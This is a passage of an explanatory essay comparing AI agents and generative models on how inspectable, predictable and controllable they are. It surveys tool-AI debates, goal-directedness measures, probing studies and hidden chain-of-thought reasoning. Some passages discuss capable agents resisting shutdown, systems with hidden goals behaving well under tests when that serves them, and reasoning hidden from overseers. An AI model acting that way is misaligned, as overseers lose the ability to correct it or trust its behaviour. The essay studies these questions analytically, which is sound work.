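# What makes an AI system inspectable, predictable and controllable: agents and generative models compared

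## What inspectable, predictable and controllable mean for agents and for generative models

An AI system is inspectable if people can see why it does what it does, predictable if they can know in advance what it will do, and controllable if they can change or stop it. People look for these properties when they have to answer for what a system does. Writers on AI safety have often tied them to the distinction between generative models and agents. Developers train a generative model to produce samples that resemble its data, such as text or images, usually in response to a prompt or another condition. An agent chooses actions in a loop with an environment, and its choices serve some outcome. Many people expect generative models to be easier to oversee than agents. This expectation predates today's language models, which complicate it because the same model can be used as either.

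Suppose a shop uses a language model to draft replies to customers. An employee reads each draft, corrects it and sends it. Later the shop connects the model to its payment system and lets it issue refunds by itself. The model hasn't changed, but the manager now has different things to find out, foresee and prevent.

### Three relations between an overseer and a system

A system is inspectable if an overseer can find out what produced a given output or action, using stated tools and resources. It is predictable if an overseer can say in advance, with a known error rate, what it will do under stated conditions. It is controllable if an overseer can change, limit or stop what it does, and the intervention has the intended effect.

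Whether a system is inspectable, predictable or controllable also depends on who is overseeing it, what they want to know, what tools they have and how much work an answer takes. The supplier of the shop's model can record every number the model computes, while the shop, which rents the model over the internet, sees only text. An engineer might spend an afternoon finding out why one draft promised free delivery, but could not do the same for ten thousand drafts.

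Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems, reproduces a standard definition of a predictable system as one that lets its stakeholders make reliable assumptions about its output. The definition refers to stakeholders but sets no error rate. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers the points at which a person can intervene, the span of their control, and how they take control and hand it back. It also suggests methods for estimating costs and handling side effects.

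In practice, a system can have one of the three properties and lack another. A strong chess engine, for example, is inspectable move by move but predictable only in its result. Anyone can predict that it will beat a club player, but hardly anyone can predict its moves, because a person who could predict them all would play as well as the engine. The programmer can still log every position the engine examined and the score it gave each one, and use that log to explain a move that nobody foresaw.

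Predicting what a system will do and controlling it are separate abilities. The club player can foresee losing to the engine but can't prevent it, while the engine's operator can switch it off at any moment. The employee who reads the shop's drafts can control what goes out, since no draft is sent without approval, but may have no idea what the next one will contain.

Inspection without control is the more worrying combination. High-frequency trading software can record every order it places for investigators to read afterwards, but it places orders faster than a person can react. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern finds Knight Capital's trading losses unsurprising for this reason. A high-frequency trading firm cannot keep many humans in the loop and stay profitable, so when something breaks, people struggle to find the fault and intervene before the losses mount.

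### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using other numbers called weights, and passes the result on. The weights are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The network computes the intermediate results, called activations, anew for every input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

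Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most language models are transformers, whose layers use attention to let each position in the text draw on the activations at other positions. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A diffusion model therefore has intermediate states too, but they are partly denoised images that an overseer cannot read as reasons for the output.

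Training usually has several stages:

- In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a very large collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable.
- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more selective set, for example good replies to customers.
- In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs or actions, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can depend on what happened afterwards, such as whether the customer closed the complaint.

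The runtime, which engineers also call a scaffold or harness, is the software that calls the model repeatedly, passes its outputs to tools and keeps its memory. A chain of thought is the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts.

Inspection is hard here even with full access. The supplier of the shop's model has every weight and can save every activation, but these numbers come without labels explaining what they represent, and nobody wrote the rule that made the model answer a complaint with an apology.

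### From outputs to actions

Write *x* for the customer's message and the shop's instructions, and *y* for the draft. The generative model defines a probability p(*y* | *x*), the probability of the output given the condition. For a language model this is a product over tokens:

p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) · p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · p(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) · …

An agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action given the history so far: π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ). The history *h*ₜ contains everything the system has observed and done up to step *t*. After each action the environment returns a new observation *o*, so the probability of a whole episode, given the first observation, is:

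π(*a*₁ | *h*₁) · P(*o*₂ | *h*₁, *a*₁) · π(*a*₂ | *h*₂) · P(*o*₃ | *h*₂, *a*₂) · …

The p of the first formula and the π of the second are the same kind of mathematical object, and one set of weights can supply both. The drafting model also works in a loop of sorts, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. The second formula differs in its P factors, which describe how the customer, the payment system and anything else respond to the model's actions. We can't learn these factors by studying the weights alone. The model's actions also change which inputs it receives next. If it refunds anyone who mentions a lawyer, more customers will mention lawyers, and last month's messages become a poor guide to next month's.

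| | The model drafts replies | The model issues refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectable | Which part of the message or the instructions led to this sentence? | Which step in the exchange led to this payment? |
| Predictable | How often will drafts misstate the returns policy, for messages like last month's? | How much will the system pay out in a month, once customers have learned what works? |
| Controllable | Does an instruction to stop promising delivery dates remove them from the drafts? | Can someone halt a refund before the money leaves, and what happens to those in progress? |

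The drafting model also affects the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system that only answers questions still influences events, because its users act on the answers, and that a prediction can alter the probability of the thing it predicts. Gwern gives the example of route planners, which only display directions but change traffic patterns because so many drivers follow them. With the drafting model, though, a person has time to reject the output before it takes effect.

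Agents have one advantage in predictability. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses with identical moves. One searches the rules for the best move, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. Now reverse the rules, so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the table produces its old moves and loses. An overseer who knows only that the first program plays to win can predict how it will behave under rules nobody has tested. For the second program the overseer needs the table itself. The same kind of inference leads safety researchers to expect that a capable agent will resist being switched off, since an agent that is off cannot reach its goal. A known goal can thus make a system easier to predict and harder to control. (Whether a given system has a goal in this sense is a separate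 matter, and it needs tests of its own.)

### The debate over tool AI

In the AI safety literature, the expectation that non-agents are easier to oversee traces fairly clearly to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI, for assuming that such AI would be an agent. His alternative was a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to take it or ask for another. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity and summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action. Karnofsky expected a very capable tool to show its reasoning transparently, with no reason to fear deliberate deception, and to let people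 experiment safely with goals before giving them to any agent.

Karnofsky states that his argument depends on programmers being able to separate the calculating step from the executing step. They can do this for the shop's model, because a line of text ordering a refund of 40 euros does nothing until the runtime passes it to the payment system. The summarising step transfers less well. A route planner's programmers wrote its scoring rule and can print the scores, but nobody wrote a scoring rule for the language model, and its explanation of a draft is just more text from the same network. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports a claim about control much better than a claim about transparency.

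One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* granted that tools and agents might differ somewhat in safety, but objected that a safe tool is not much easier to design than a safe agent, even though the word "tool" sounds safer. Another commenter, a system administrator, said that people usually automate a task by first writing something that answers a question and then, once it answers reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had learned to do this safely only through many errors, and still met surprises. The shop has followed the same course with its refunds.

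Gwern turned that observation into a general argument with two parts. The first is economic and rests on Amdahl's law. If human review takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. Suppose a reply takes the shop 90 seconds, 60 of which the employee spends reading. Instant drafting would make the process only one and a half times faster, and further gains would require less reading. Second, Gwern argues that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, computation and experiments learns more from the same resources. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it should do at least as well as a tool, but Gwern adds that it needs enough data to learn when acting does not help.

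Gwern also doubts that the human check would last, because people examine a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. In "advanced chess", where human players consult chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake.

This argument is mainly about which systems people will build and keep. It doesn't dispute that a tool under real human review is easier to stop, but it predicts that there will be less review over time. The commercial half of the argument has held up. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page from a website that accompanies a book on AI risk, notes that the laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The page also claims that training for effectiveness itself makes systems behave more like agents, but this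 causal claim needs more support than the incidents it lists. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool's advice can also lead to agency. If an owner asks a tool for the best plan within the owner's resources, that plan may be to let the tool act, since the tool is one of those resources.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defended a different version of the non-agent view, in which advanced AI would consist of many services, each with a bounded task, some of them provided by agents. A translation service, for example, takes in text, returns a translation and stops. Drexler did not expect anyone to understand the networks inside, and instead proposed inspecting and controlling what passes in and out of them. A component cannot pass on information it never received, and an overseer can watch which services a system calls. A request for recipes from a food-production system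 is unremarkable, but a request for help synthesising neurotoxins should trigger a warning. Drexler conceded that competitive pressure for speed can push people to hand over tactical decisions, but thought strategic decisions less exposed to this pressure, because speed matters less there and people can evaluate the advice.

Developers now train one model on very broad data and sell it for translation, programming and customer service, so one of Drexler's assumptions no longer fits. He expected systems to reliably lack abilities far from their task, so that a translation system would be unable to guide a vehicle. The shop can still rely on its model having no access to the payment system, but it can't assume that the model learned nothing about fraud in training.

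Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most developed recent version of the non-agent argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, and they drop the assumption that ordinary generative models are safe by default. They argue that a model that learns to imitate human writing plausibly learns to imitate human drives too, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes this worse by rewarding outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. They propose instead a Predictor that assigns probabilities to statements about the world. Most of its training data takes the form "someone claimed *x*", so the Predictor treats an expression of a goal as evidence to explain. Its training never uses the consequences of a deployed prediction as a reward. Any agency the system needs sits in separate code that people can audit, which withholds an answer when the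 Predictor's own estimate of the added harm is above a threshold.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, and the paper lists requirements for converting raw text into attributed claims but does not give a finished algorithm. The result also does not cover honest mistakes or human misuse, and it does not prevent anyone from building the Predictor into an agent.

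### Architecture, training and tooling

These proposals differ in how much they rely on architecture, training and tooling for safety. Architecture is the structure of the network's computation, including its layers, attention, loops and memory, which developers fix before training. Training comprises the data, objectives and rewards that set the weights. Tooling is everything around the trained model: the runtime, permissions, logs, monitors and methods of analysis. Karnofsky's distinction is mostly about tooling, because it depends on whether the last instruction displays an action or executes it, though it also assumes an architecture with a separate scoring step. Drexler relies on tooling at the boundaries and on training that narrows what each component can do. Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on training and use tooling to contain whatever agency remains.

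When the shop let its model issue refunds, it changed only the tooling. It could also change the training, by rewarding the model for every complaint closed, or the architecture, by switching to a model that does more of its reasoning internally. Commercial products usually differ in more than one of these ways. Developers who sell a model for agentic work have often rewarded it in training for finishing such work, so comparing a chatbot with an agent on the market mixes the effect of the permissions with the effect of the rewards.

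## Deciding whether a system is an agent, a generative model or both

On product pages, "agent" often means only that a model can call tools. In the stricter sense, an agent interacts with an environment in a loop, and its choices serve an outcome. An overseer can confirm the loop by reading the software. Confirming that the choices serve an outcome takes more work, because a program can repeatedly pay refunds just by following a fixed rule.

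To classify a system, an overseer draws the boundaries between the model, the runtime and the environment, then finds where the system keeps its goals and memory and where it decides whether to continue. The overseer then lists the signals used to train the model and tests whether some goal predicts its behaviour. A system can be both an agent and a generative model, and the classification can depend on where the boundary is drawn. For example, the shop's weights may be a generative model, while the weights and the refund software together form an agent.

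### Where goals, memory and stopping sit

In the shop's refund system, the supplier hosts the model, the shop's software is the runtime, and the environment includes the customer and the bank. Many statements about "the system" are true of only some of these parts. For example, the model keeps nothing between calls, but the refund system can use information about a customer from months earlier because the runtime pastes old notes into new prompts.

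*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the line between the learned model and the engineered runtime the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. Only text, structured data and function calls cross this line. Where the cut is strong, the runtime holds the permissions, the memory and the rules for retrying and stopping, and the model has access to them only if the runtime writes them into the prompt. The shop's manager can then read and edit the goal in an instruction ("resolve complaints within the returns policy"), the memory in a database, and the stopping rule in a line of code that ends the loop after eight tool calls. If a supplier instead trained the model to choose which notes to keep and when to stop, the manager's code might look much the same, but the stopping rule would be somewhere in the weights.

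The essay distinguishes three designs by where these decisions are made:

| Design | What decides when to act, remember and stop | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded service | People and institutions, with tight limits in the runtime | Planning, checking and drafting without lasting power to act | No autonomous work, and people may trust bad advice |
| Cartesian agent | A learned model proposes, and a runtime executes and restricts | Quick to build, with tool calls that developers can log or block | Sensitive to prompt and memory formats, and errors accumulate over long tasks |
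| Integrated agent | Mostly the learned system | Steadier behaviour where feedback is fast and constant | Fewer points at which an overseer can read or block a decision |

The shop started with a bounded service and now has a Cartesian agent. It could still easily go back by disconnecting the payment system. An integrated agent, such as a robot controller that learns perception, memory and movement together, may have no separate part to disconnect, so the only option may be to switch the whole system off. The advantages and disadvantages in the table are mostly expectations based on reasoning. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* draws on experience with existing systems but reports no experiment that compares the three designs.

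One drawback of Cartesian agents is that small changes to a prompt template or memory format can change their behaviour even when the task stays the same, which makes them harder to predict. A poorly designed runtime can therefore hide what a model is able to do, and a small fix can make the system much more capable. If the shop tests its refund system and then tidies up the runtime, the old test results may no longer apply.

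### What the training rewarded

The boundary between a model and its runtime does not show how developers trained the model. The same runtime can be used with a pure next-token predictor, a model trained by reinforcement learning, or a text-diffusion model, which refines a whole passage at once. The overseer therefore needs a separate list of training signals and should check whether each signal's score depended on the consequences of the model's outputs.

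In pre-training, a model cannot improve its score by changing the world, because the next word of a stored document is the same whatever the model predicts. Fine-tuning on stored examples of good replies is similar. In reinforcement learning, however, the reward can depend on the consequences of what the model does, so training can favour whole sequences of behaviour that lead to an outcome.

A reward is still only a clue to the goal a model has learned. If the supplier rewarded closed complaints, the model may have learned to solve customers' problems, to pay anyone who complains twice, or to write apologies so long that people give up, since all three would have earned reward. The overseer can use the list of signals to decide which goals to test for.

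Reinforcement learning can also move control across the Cartesian cut. Developers increasingly train models on long sequences of tool use, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that the models then learn to choose tools, recover from errors and decide when to stop, even if the old protocol stays in place. An accurate diagram of the runtime may therefore not show where decisions are made.

### A measure of goal-directedness

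*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to test a suspected goal against a system's behaviour. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal with some degree of competence than by guessing at random among the available options.

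A utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a score, represents the goal. For every average score that is attainable, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that attains it while being as random as possible in all other respects. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. If π is the system's actual policy and π′ ranges over these maximally random policies, then

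MEG(π, *U*) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*k*) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, *d* is the option taken, *s* is the information available at the time and *k* is the number of options. E is the average over the situations and choices that the system's own behaviour produces. For a single decision, π′(*d* | *s*) is proportional to exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]), where β is the system's competence. The policy is random at β = 0 and gets closer to always choosing the best option as β grows.

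Suppose the refund system can either pay or refuse each claim, and the manager suspects that its goal is to pay valid claims and refuse invalid ones. It takes the goal-serving action 90% of the time. The best predictor in the set then gives that action a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to β ≈ 1.1 if a right decision scores +1 and a wrong one −1. The result is

0.9 · ln 0.9 + 0.1 · ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.33 + 0.69 ≈ 0.37 nats per decision

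A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A system that always took the goal-serving action would score the maximum of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. One that took it 80% of the time would score 0.19, and one that chose by coin toss would score zero.

The score measures evidence that the system is pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random. Over ten such decisions, it adds up to about 3.7 nats, or odds of roughly 40 to 1. But random choice is a weak baseline. If 90% of claims are valid, a program that pays every claim also takes the goal-serving action 90% of the time and scores 0.37. The manager can detect this by testing with equal numbers of valid and invalid claims, where the program's score drops to zero. A system that got nine out of ten decisions wrong would also score 0.37, because the formula treats reliably avoiding an outcome the same as reliably pursuing it. MacDermott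 and colleagues note that multiplying by a sign would distinguish the two.

Overseers often have no particular goal in mind. They can then use MEG to search a family of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour, though the search gives only a lower bound when the family is a neural network. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG with both stated and unknown goals in a small grid where a simulated agent walks to a goal square beside a cliff while wind pushes it off course. Scores fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. When they enlarged the goal area, the score for the stated goal also fell, because success was easier and so gave less evidence of a goal. The search over unknown goals still returned high scores, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted its behaviour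 better than the stated goal did.

They also prove that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through some nearer state, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer state as towards the distant outcome. An overseer who worries about a system's goals for next year can therefore look for evidence in next week's behaviour, provided that next week's records include the variables that describe the nearer state.

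The measure's main weakness is that its result depends on the choice of variables. Any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little use in measuring a language model against the text it produces. Leaving out the variable that matters, on the other hand, makes a purposeful system look aimless. The calculation also requires running different policies in the environment, which the shop can do with simulated customers but hardly with real ones. The score also holds only for the situations tested, so two nearly identical systems can score very differently if one early choice sends them into different situations.

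### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure. One of their technical cases modifies an example that MacDermott and colleagues use to illustrate MEG, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a grid. If the cheese is removed, every path is equally good, and random wandering looks the same as a search. MEG gives zero, but that is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. This is a fair warning about how to interpret a zero, and MacDermott and colleagues similarly describe a low score as a lack of evidence. Ability can also affect the result, since a weak system may fail at a goal it pursues. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a later method by Everitt and colleagues that estimates what a system can do, then measures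 how fully it uses that ability.

Deciding how specifically to describe a system's goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The refund system may be trying to pay valid claims, close complaints or keep conversations short, and the shop's records may fit all three. An experiment can distinguish any two goals that would lead to different actions in some situation, but it cannot test an endless list of possible goals.

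MEG is harder to calculate when several agents interact. If two mice watch each other and move at the same time, each mouse's decision depends on the other's, which creates a loop in the causal diagram that MEG's calculations cannot handle. Methods from game theory can resolve the loop, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The shop faces a version of this problem once its customers adapt to the refund system.

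Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not settle the question either. Different networks can implement the same goal in different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the network, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probing a particular model, because an investigator can observe that model's activations on chosen inputs instead of comparing the weights of many networks.

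Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system. They recommend observing systems in realistic simulations instead, though they accept that the measures may still be useful tools. Fit is most of what an overseer needs for a forecast. The manager can act on the finding that "pays valid claims" predicts this system's decisions on this kind of complaint, whether or not the system really has that goal. The objection does rule out treating the score as a permanent property of the model and assuming it holds for new customers or a new runtime.

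### Combining behaviour and internals

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a study of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The researchers gave the model a text map of a square grid and had it move to a goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open floors to dense mazes. The researchers counted how many moves were optimal, meaning on a shortest path to the goal.

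On the smallest grids, 97.3% of moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The share was 100% on open floors and 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. We would expect this if the moves depend on the goal's position and not on habits such as "turn right".

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When there were two equally short routes and one held a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instruction to reach the goal competes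 with an association from training, since keys in games usually mean progress. An overseer who read only the instruction would have missed this influence.

The internal part of the study used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a model's activations. A nonlinear probe recovered the contents of the grid's cells with about 70% accuracy, and 75.7% at best, while a linear probe reached only 39.1% in the same setting. The recovered maps were blurry. They showed the positions of the model and the goal to within about two steps but often missed walls.

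These maps make it possible to test whether a wrong move was sensible given a mistaken picture of the maze, which behaviour alone cannot show. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% on average were optimal on the map that the probe recovered. That supports the idea that many errors come from a poor picture of the maze, although some matches must be luck, because a position often has more than one optimal move. Overall, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the recovered map, compared with an average of about 87% on the real grid, so the real grid was still the better guide to behaviour. The recovered map did better when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, but a looser standard would probably raise the score of almost any system moving through the maze.

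Arghal and colleagues also used probes to look for plans in the model's activations. The probes identified the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model wrote its reasoning and 66.5% just before it acted, compared with 25% by chance. They recovered the first five moves exactly in only 7.3% of cases, though chance would give about 0.1%. The accuracy of the map fell from 75% before the written reasoning to 60% after it. The researchers think that the reasoning makes the activations encode less about the layout of the maze and more about the next step.

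The causal evidence is the weakest part of the study. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can overwrite its activations and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. In this study, it did so only when all layers were overwritten at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action. Changing one layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The study gives good evidence that the maze-walker behaves as if it had a goal and that its activations contain relevant information, but it does not show that the recovered map affects its moves.

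### Characters and chat models

A base model is a language model that has only been through pre-training. It can write the lines of a detective, a swindler or a chess champion, all of whom have goals. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus proposed distinguishing the model from its characters. The model resembles the laws of physics, which determine how everything moves without preferring any result, and the characters resemble things governed by those laws. On this view, a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any objective, up to the limit of its ability.

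The classification procedure clearly identifies such a model as a generative model, not an agent. The goal is in the prompt, the memory is the text so far, and the training signal did not depend on consequences. If the prompt introduces a salesman who wants to avoid paying refunds, a single utility function may predict the next fifty replies very well. If the first line is changed to introduce a different character, that function no longer predicts the replies, because the goal was the salesman's and the weights can continue the text of any character.

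The shop can take only limited comfort from this conceptual argument, because the customer loses real money if the runtime carries out whatever the salesman writes. The argument does show that prediction has to start with the character that a given prompt will evoke, and a customer can write part of that prompt.

Reinforcement learning rewards a chat model for playing one character, usually a helpful assistant, across many kinds of prompts, so some of what a base model takes from the prompt comes from the chat model's weights instead. An overseer can test how much by changing the role, the wording and the instructions, and checking whether the same goal still predicts the behaviour. The useless keys in the maze study are a small example of an influence that persists despite an instruction to do something else. They also show the limits of inferring causes from behaviour, because a preference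 for keys could come from pre-training on text about games as easily as from any reward.

A chat model that drafts replies is therefore still a generative model, but the effects of its outputs have shaped it during training. It may also act in a loop without any tools, because in a long conversation its replies are actions and the customer's answers are observations. The shop's employee breaks that loop only by actually changing or rejecting drafts.

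### Acting by sequence prediction

Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, produces an agent from a training signal that looks purely generative. The developers take recorded episodes, for example from video games, and write each one as a repeating sequence of the total reward still to come, the current state and the action taken. A transformer learns to predict the actions in these sequences, much as a language model learns to predict words.

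To use the model, an operator enters the reward they want along with the current state, and the model outputs an action typical of episodes that went on to earn that much. The runtime carries out the action, lowers the target by any reward received, adds the new state to the input and runs the model again. In a demonstration by Chen, Lu and colleagues, a model trained only on random walks through a network of points could find shortest paths when given the highest return as its target. On Atari games and simulated robots, the method matched or beat the leading techniques of the time for learning from recorded data.

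The model learns only to match the records, and this training never rewards it for the results of its own actions. Yet in use it acts in a loop, and its choices are organised around the requested reward, so it meets both conditions for an agent. Its goal is a number in its input that anyone can read and change. If the operator asks for a low score, the model will tend to play badly.

That makes the goal unusually easy to inspect and adjust, but the method works poorly when results depend partly on luck. Suppose the shop trained such a model on old refund cases and asked for the best result, a closed complaint with no money paid. Some past cases ended that way because an employee refused a valid claim and the customer forgot about it. The model would learn to associate refusals with the best result and would refuse valid claims, even though most customers do not forget.

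### Agents that contain a model of their world

Decision Transformer shows that a predictor can act. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a capable agent must contain a predictor. The paper uses "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. This is narrower than current usage, which covers everything from learned simulators to video generators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Since one can draw samples from the estimated probabilities, they form a generative model of the environment.

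The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and takes a goal as input, and its choices contain no randomness. Goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or either-or combinations of such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then compute an estimate *p̂* of each transition probability *p*, with an error of at most

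|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent handles sequences of 101 sub-goals with a failure rate of 0.1, and the true probability is 0.3, the estimate will be within about 7 percentage points of that value.

The extraction works by offering the agent bets, without looking at its activations. Suppose we want to know how often a voucher makes an angry customer withdraw a complaint. We give the agent a choice between two goals. In one it must begin with action A, then offer the voucher on 20 occasions and see at most *k* withdrawals. In the other it must begin with action B, then do the same and see more than *k*. Once it reaches an angry customer and offers the voucher, it can't influence the answer, so it can only pick the likelier bet, and its opening action shows which one it picked. We repeat the query for each *k* from 0 to 20. If the agent switches from B to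 A at around *k* = 6, it is acting as though the voucher works about 30% of the time.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The probabilities became more accurate as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

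The result does not apply to agents that only ever pursue outcomes that must follow immediately after their first action. Such an agent's policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities, because the predictive model only becomes necessary when an agent looks several steps ahead. The bound also allows large relative errors for small probabilities, so an agent can be very competent and still have no useful estimate of a one-in-a-million disaster.

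*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The agent may now act randomly, as long as its failure rate is below one half, and it may see only part of the state. The cap is needed because a coin-flipping agent would get every such bet right half the time, and its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that don't act randomly, Cifuentes also showed that either-or goals with just two branches are enough. Cifuentes points out that in the version for partly hidden environments, the goals refer to the true state, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals instead refer to what the agent can observe, the guarantee may not hold.

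The theorem implies that a system can be both an agent and a generative model, and that an overseer could in principle do some inspection without access to the weights. In practice it is of little use for language-model agents, because even the 20-state test environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, and a customer-service conversation has far more possible states. The theorem also proves only that the policy encodes this information. Researchers have found signs of planning inside some game-playing networks, but whether a particular agent plans with its world model has to be tested separately.

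### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper by Bengio and co-authors, proposes building a predictor without an agent. Its "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other weighs those theories to answer questions and assigns each answer a probability. The system could help with research, and it could act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another system's proposed action will cause harm. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* classifies it as a bounded service. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues developed the same idea in the Predictor they described in 2026.

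The main objection is that a predictor can simulate goals or acquire them. Simulation is easier to show. To predict accurately what a skilled fraudster will write next, a system has to work out what would help the fraud succeed, so its answer will contain a usable plan. Training on attributed claims ("someone wrote *x*") should help keep the predictor from adopting the fraudster's role, but if somebody asks for an accurate prediction, the answer will still contain the plan.

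It would be worse if the network acquired a goal, and this is harder to establish. Training selects for accurate predictions, so a network that predicted well as a means to its own goal would score the same as one without such a goal. Arghal and colleagues raise this problem for behavioural tests in general, since a system with the wrong goals may behave well when that serves them. The proof by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues resolves the problem only if its assumptions hold. However, the fact that a hidden goal is compatible with good predictions is no reason to think that training would favour one.

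Users can also supply the goal. Richens and colleagues point out that a world model and a goal are enough to compute a policy, which is called planning. If a shop asked a Scientist AI which refunds would keep the most customers and had its runtime pay them automatically, the shop would again be running an agent.

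## Measuring how much reasoning an architecture can hide between readable steps

After locating a system's goals, memory and stopping rule, an overseer needs to find the steps in its work that a person can read. In the shop's system, these are the customer's messages, the drafts, the calls to the payment system and any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Between these steps, the network does arithmetic that nobody can read directly. The architecture limits how long that arithmetic can run before the next text appears, and engineers can estimate this limit before they train the model.

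### Why a transformer has to write things down

Suppose a model has to calculate a refund that depends on the purchase date, a return period that is longer over the holidays, a voucher that covered part of the price and a fee for opened boxes. Each calculation uses the result of the one before. In a transformer, each layer works on the activations of the layer below, at its own position in the text and at earlier positions. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but never from a high layer back to a low one. Each pass ends with the model producing a token, and only that token can carry the result back to the lower layers. If the refund takes more consecutive steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down some of the intermediate results.

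Developers introduced written reasoning to make models more capable, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* calls its safety value a coincidence.

The limit applies only to work that must happen in sequence. A transformer can compare a complaint with a thousand earlier sentences in a single pass, because none of those comparisons depends on another. A model that recognises a fraudulent message this way may never write down that it did so.

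### Counting steps with circuits

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the limit on hidden reasoning by circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. The paper treats the network as a circuit, in which numbers travel along wires into gates and no wire loops back. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function made of smooth pieces to one number. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to an output. Counting layers is less reliable because there is no agreed rule for what counts as a layer, and some layers do more consecutive work than others.

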